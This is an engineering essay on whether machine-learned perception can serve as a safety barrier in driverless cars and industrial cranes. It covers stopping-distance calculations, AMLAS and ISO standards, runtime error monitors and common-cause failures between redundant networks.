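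The other difficult case is a system that needs uninterrupted control. A driverless car on a busy road must keep steering and braking correctly, so cutting the power does not make it safe. A backup controller would also need to know where the road and the people are, which again requires learned perception.

Markussen and colleagues expect increasing automation to move the petroleum industry into a "grey area" where complex functions have to work continuously to keep people safe, as they already do in cars, trains and aircraft. Norway's lenient rules for control software are based on the assumption that an independent barrier will catch the software's failures. That assumption is wrong where nothing independent can detect a failure, so the leniency is hard to defend in those cases.

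### Can simpler equipment do the job?

Winther and Fredriksen distinguish safe AI from the safe use of AI, and worry that researchers concentrate too much on safe AI. Testing alone cannot prove a model safe, so developers who want proof have to restrict its type, training or outputs. Each restriction may reduce the performance that made AI attractive. Winther and Fredriksen would first look for a design in which safety does not depend on the model.

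Their example is a car that uses AI to interpret its camera images. AI can run the adaptive cruise control and warn of cars in the blind spot, because its mistakes do little harm as long as a separate function prevents collisions. Lane assistance and collision avoidance are safety functions, but in their view neither needs AI. A cable under the road could guide the car, and collision avoidance could use simple rules with radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

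The cable might work in a port or a mine, where one company owns the roads, but on public roads somebody would have to lay it under every lane. The claim about collision avoidance matters more, and Winther and Fredriksen give no data for it.

Some arithmetic shows the difficulty. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m a second. If its sensors take half a second to confirm an obstacle and it then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in

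13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20.7 m.

Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.2 m. To be sure of stopping, the car may have to react when the pedestrian is still 2.2 m to the side of its path, perhaps on the pavement. A car that braked for everybody that close would be useless in a busy street, but one that braked only for people already in its lane would react too late when somebody stepped out just ahead. Radar and lidar can show that a pedestrian is walking towards the road, but most people who do so stop at the kerb, and position and speed alone do not reveal who will stop.

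Before the Tempe crash, Uber had delayed emergency braking for fear of false alarms. The factory system's good results came from simulations that assumed perfect sensors, and the pedestrian was already crossing the road, which is an easier case than somebody stepping off a kerb.

The evidence from real sensor data is less clear. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran a learned lidar detector on about 50 minutes of recorded driving. In 15 per cent of individual scans, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. A simple rule might do better than this suggests, because it only has to detect that something solid is there, whereas the study counted a miss whenever the detector failed to report the right kind of object within 3 m of its true position.

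Many errors are also harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how much speed a car would lose by slowing for an object that does not exist, and how hard it would have to brake for an object it had missed. On two public datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a serious error. This favours Winther and Fredriksen, because a simple barrier would only have to deal with the serious minority. But the calculation uses recorded data, and Kaul and colleagues say it cannot replace tests in which the car responds.

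Simple rules with radar or lidar therefore seem to make a good last barrier against something solid straight ahead, but not a complete safety function for a city street. They come closer at low speed, because at 30 km/h the same car stops in about 9 m and has to react only to pedestrians within 1.6 m of its path. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving, and that developers who cannot assure it then have no realistic way forward.

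### Adding AI to a barrier that people activate

Koelemij finds AI in independent safety functions extremely difficult to justify, and potentially dangerous. A model that may be wrong for reasons nobody can trace is a poor safeguard against a controller's errors. He argues that an autonomous system should never both optimise a process and protect it. He also notes that process engineers prefer removing a hazard to controlling it. A crane's owner could apply this preference by fencing off the lifting area and fitting a switch that stops the lift when somebody opens the gate.

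On decks with no room for a fence, AI could supplement manual activation, as Markussen and colleagues suggest for the longer term. A camera system could stop the lift when it detects somebody under the load, while the crane operator keeps the stop button.

Suppose the operator fails to stop the lift in 1 of 10 such situations and the camera system fails in 4 of 10. If they fail independently, both fail in

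0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04,

or 1 situation in 25. Even a mediocre model more than halves the risk. But if the operator comes to rely on the camera and now fails 3 times in 10, the result is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is worse than the operator alone. Fog could also hide the person from both. A company that adds such a system should measure how well operators perform with it in place.

This arrangement avoids much of Koelemij's objection, because the AI system can trigger a stop but cannot prevent one. False alarms are still a problem, since each one leaves a load hanging in the air.

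### Assuring a learned component

If a learned model has to be the barrier, its developers must show that it is good enough. Engineers normally show that a program meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this seldom feasible for learned behaviour and would compensate with a well-assured monitor. In a car, however, a monitor that checks for pedestrians has the same perception problem as the model it monitors.

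Developers can make the task smaller by limiting the conditions in which the system operates. The car industry calls these limits the operational design domain. For a driverless car, it might include mapped city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, and exclude snow. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such domains to the limits on pressure and temperature that protect a nuclear plant. The comparison works for speed, location and time of day, which simple devices can check. It works less well for camera images, because no simple device can detect that a pedestrian is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data.

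The training data are supposed to cover the domain, but "cover" is hard to define. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that an image consists of so many numbers that every new image is far from all the training images. Many developers also use data collected for another purpose.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), proposed by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, is a method for organising this work. Developers repeat its six stages as they learn more, and each stage produces evidence for a safety case. The table shows the stages applied to an invented pedestrian detector.

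| Stage | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the model's role in the safety of the whole system | The car must notice any pedestrian ahead from at least 25 m away |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that role into requirements that a test can check | The model finds the pedestrian in at least three of any five successive images, including in rain and low sun |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | The images include wheelchairs, prams and people carrying large objects |
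| 4. Model learning | Train the model and justify the choices | The developers record why they preferred one network to another |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model on data kept apart from its development | A separate team tests it on streets that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model and check that the assumptions still hold | The car refuses to start automated driving in snow |

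At ten images a second, five images take half a second, which is the reaction time in the stopping calculation. The 25 m distance then leaves about 4 m to spare. The method's main strength is this chain from hazard to test, but it does not make the model accurate. A detector that fails the fifth-stage test has no safety case, however well its developers have documented the other five stages.

Winther and Fredriksen describe AMLAS as limited to the learned component. Three road-vehicle documents cover more of the surrounding system. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken, because the system meets a situation beyond its abilities or somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way. It applies, for example, when the camera and the network work as designed but the network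 does not recognise a man carrying a mattress. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards and addresses AI components, including their requirements, data, testing and monitoring in service.

Monitoring in service matters because conditions change after testing. A detector trained before electric scooters became common might not recognise a person riding one. DNV (2026) argues more generally that assessing AI once is not enough, because it does not behave as a fixed, predictable component.

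### Can a monitor tell when the detector is wrong?

Any detector will miss some people, so developers add monitors that estimate during operation whether the detector is likely to be wrong. If it is, the car can slow down and keep a greater distance, as the National Academies recommend for vehicles that meet something unfamiliar.

One common technique is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. However, unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong. For example, a person who is far away or half hidden in a photograph is easy to miss but not unusual. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three out-of-distribution methods with a detector that looked for people in ordinary photographs. On its own, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. Each method then rejected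 the images it rated as suspicious, with a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms. In the remaining images, the detector found 65.1 to 65.5 per cent of the people, so the methods hardly helped.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor compares signals inside the detector with the output of a second, general-purpose vision network. It learns from labelled examples which combinations go with missed people. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the accepted images. The monitor therefore cuts misses in those images by a factor of about 2.3, but the car still needs another way to deal with the images it rejects.

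The monitor was much less effective on unfamiliar images. Across six sets, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. For bad weather, the most relevant set for a car, it rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, which reduced the shortfall from 100 per cent by a factor of about 1.2. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives a figure of about 85 per cent for unfamiliar images too.

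Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that summarises their lidar detector's internal signals over several successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed something. The table shows how many false alarms their best version gave.

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | Share of frames without a miss that it also flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
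| 95% | 76% |

At 99 per cent, every version they tested flagged more than nine-tenths of the good frames. Even the 90 per cent setting is hardly usable alone. With 918 bad frames and 5,101 good ones, the share of frames with an alarm is

(0.90 × 918 + 0.64 × 5,101) / 6,019 ≈ 0.68.

A car that slowed at every alarm would be slowing two-thirds of the time, so Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism by itself. They also tested the detector's own confidence, which was worse than chance at identifying frames with a miss. This is probably because those frames tend to contain more objects, and the detector usually assigns high confidence to at least one of them.

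The results may look worse than they are, because the monitor had to predict every miss, including harmless ones. A monitor trained only on the serious errors that Kaul and colleagues identify might give fewer pointless alarms, but that would need testing.

### Do different networks fail together?

Engineers often deal with an unreliable component by adding a second, different one. A car could have two networks with different training data or different sensors, and brake if either detects a person. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same person.

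Suppose each network misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each network's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a person hidden by glare, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about once in 900. The second network then reduces the misses by a factor of 9 instead of 100. This is the common-cause problem of the tank's double trip, but nobody can inspect two networks for a shared weakness as they might inspect two valves.

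Developers can measure joint failures by running both networks on the same labelled images and counting the people that both miss. To support a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 typical pedestrians with no joint misses. Counting how often the networks disagree is no substitute, because a joint miss produces no disagreement. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares different AI perception models in an automated vehicle, and reports that it detected inconsistencies between them. The evaluation was qualitative, so it supports the idea but does not show how much protection the monitor gives. Such a monitor cannot raise an alarm when both models miss the same person.

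Zimmermann and colleagues' results indirectly suggest that networks with very different training may still fail on the same inputs. Their monitor uses two such networks, yet it helped least on unfamiliar images, where the detector was also at its worst. The threshold may partly explain this, since it came from ordinary photographs, but the result would also be expected if both networks became less reliable on the same images. Different sensors are probably a better source of independence than different training, because darkness that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

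The same problem applies to successive images from one camera. The National Academies contrast a 5 per cent error rate, which is excellent for recognising objects in photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical systems can require. They consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts errors per image and the second usually counts failures per hour, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many images. If the errors were independent, a network that misses pedestrians in 5 per cent of images would miss the same pedestrian in all of five successive images with a probability of 0.05⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷. But a pedestrian in a dark coat at night looks much the same in all five, so the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

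### Control that has to keep working

For functions that must never lapse, Markussen and colleagues' remaining strategy is to build the control function itself to high integrity. Under IEC 61508, such a function is a safety function in continuous use. The evidence for its integrity comes largely from how the supplier manages the whole development. Its software runs on certified components, such as special versions of the operating systems VxWorks and QNX. Few people in Norway have experience with this, because few Norwegian companies supply safety-critical controls for aircraft, trains or cars. An oil company that wanted such a learned function would probably have to look for a supplier in one of those industries.

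Two-out-of-three voting among computers protects against a hardware failure, but if all three run the same network, they will all make the same mistake on the same image. Some AI systems also give different outputs for the same input, and Markussen and colleagues warn that this makes them harder to qualify and maintain.

A more promising approach is to shorten the time for which the system depends on the learned function. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in two seconds. If the car detects that its perception has failed, a simple controller could brake along the last path known to be clear, relying on old information for only those two seconds. At 110 km/h, stopping at the same braking rate takes more than four seconds and 67 m, and braking that hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. Braking more gently, at 3 m/s², takes about ten seconds, and the path may not stay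 clear for that long.

The design in *Connected Dependability Cage* includes an automatic switch to a conventional fallback, but the evaluation covered only the monitors. Even a perfect switch would depend on a monitor detecting the failure. If the network misses a pedestrian and no monitor detects the error, the car drives on until the pedestrian is close enough to trigger a simple radar rule. By then, the car may only be able to reduce the force of the impact.
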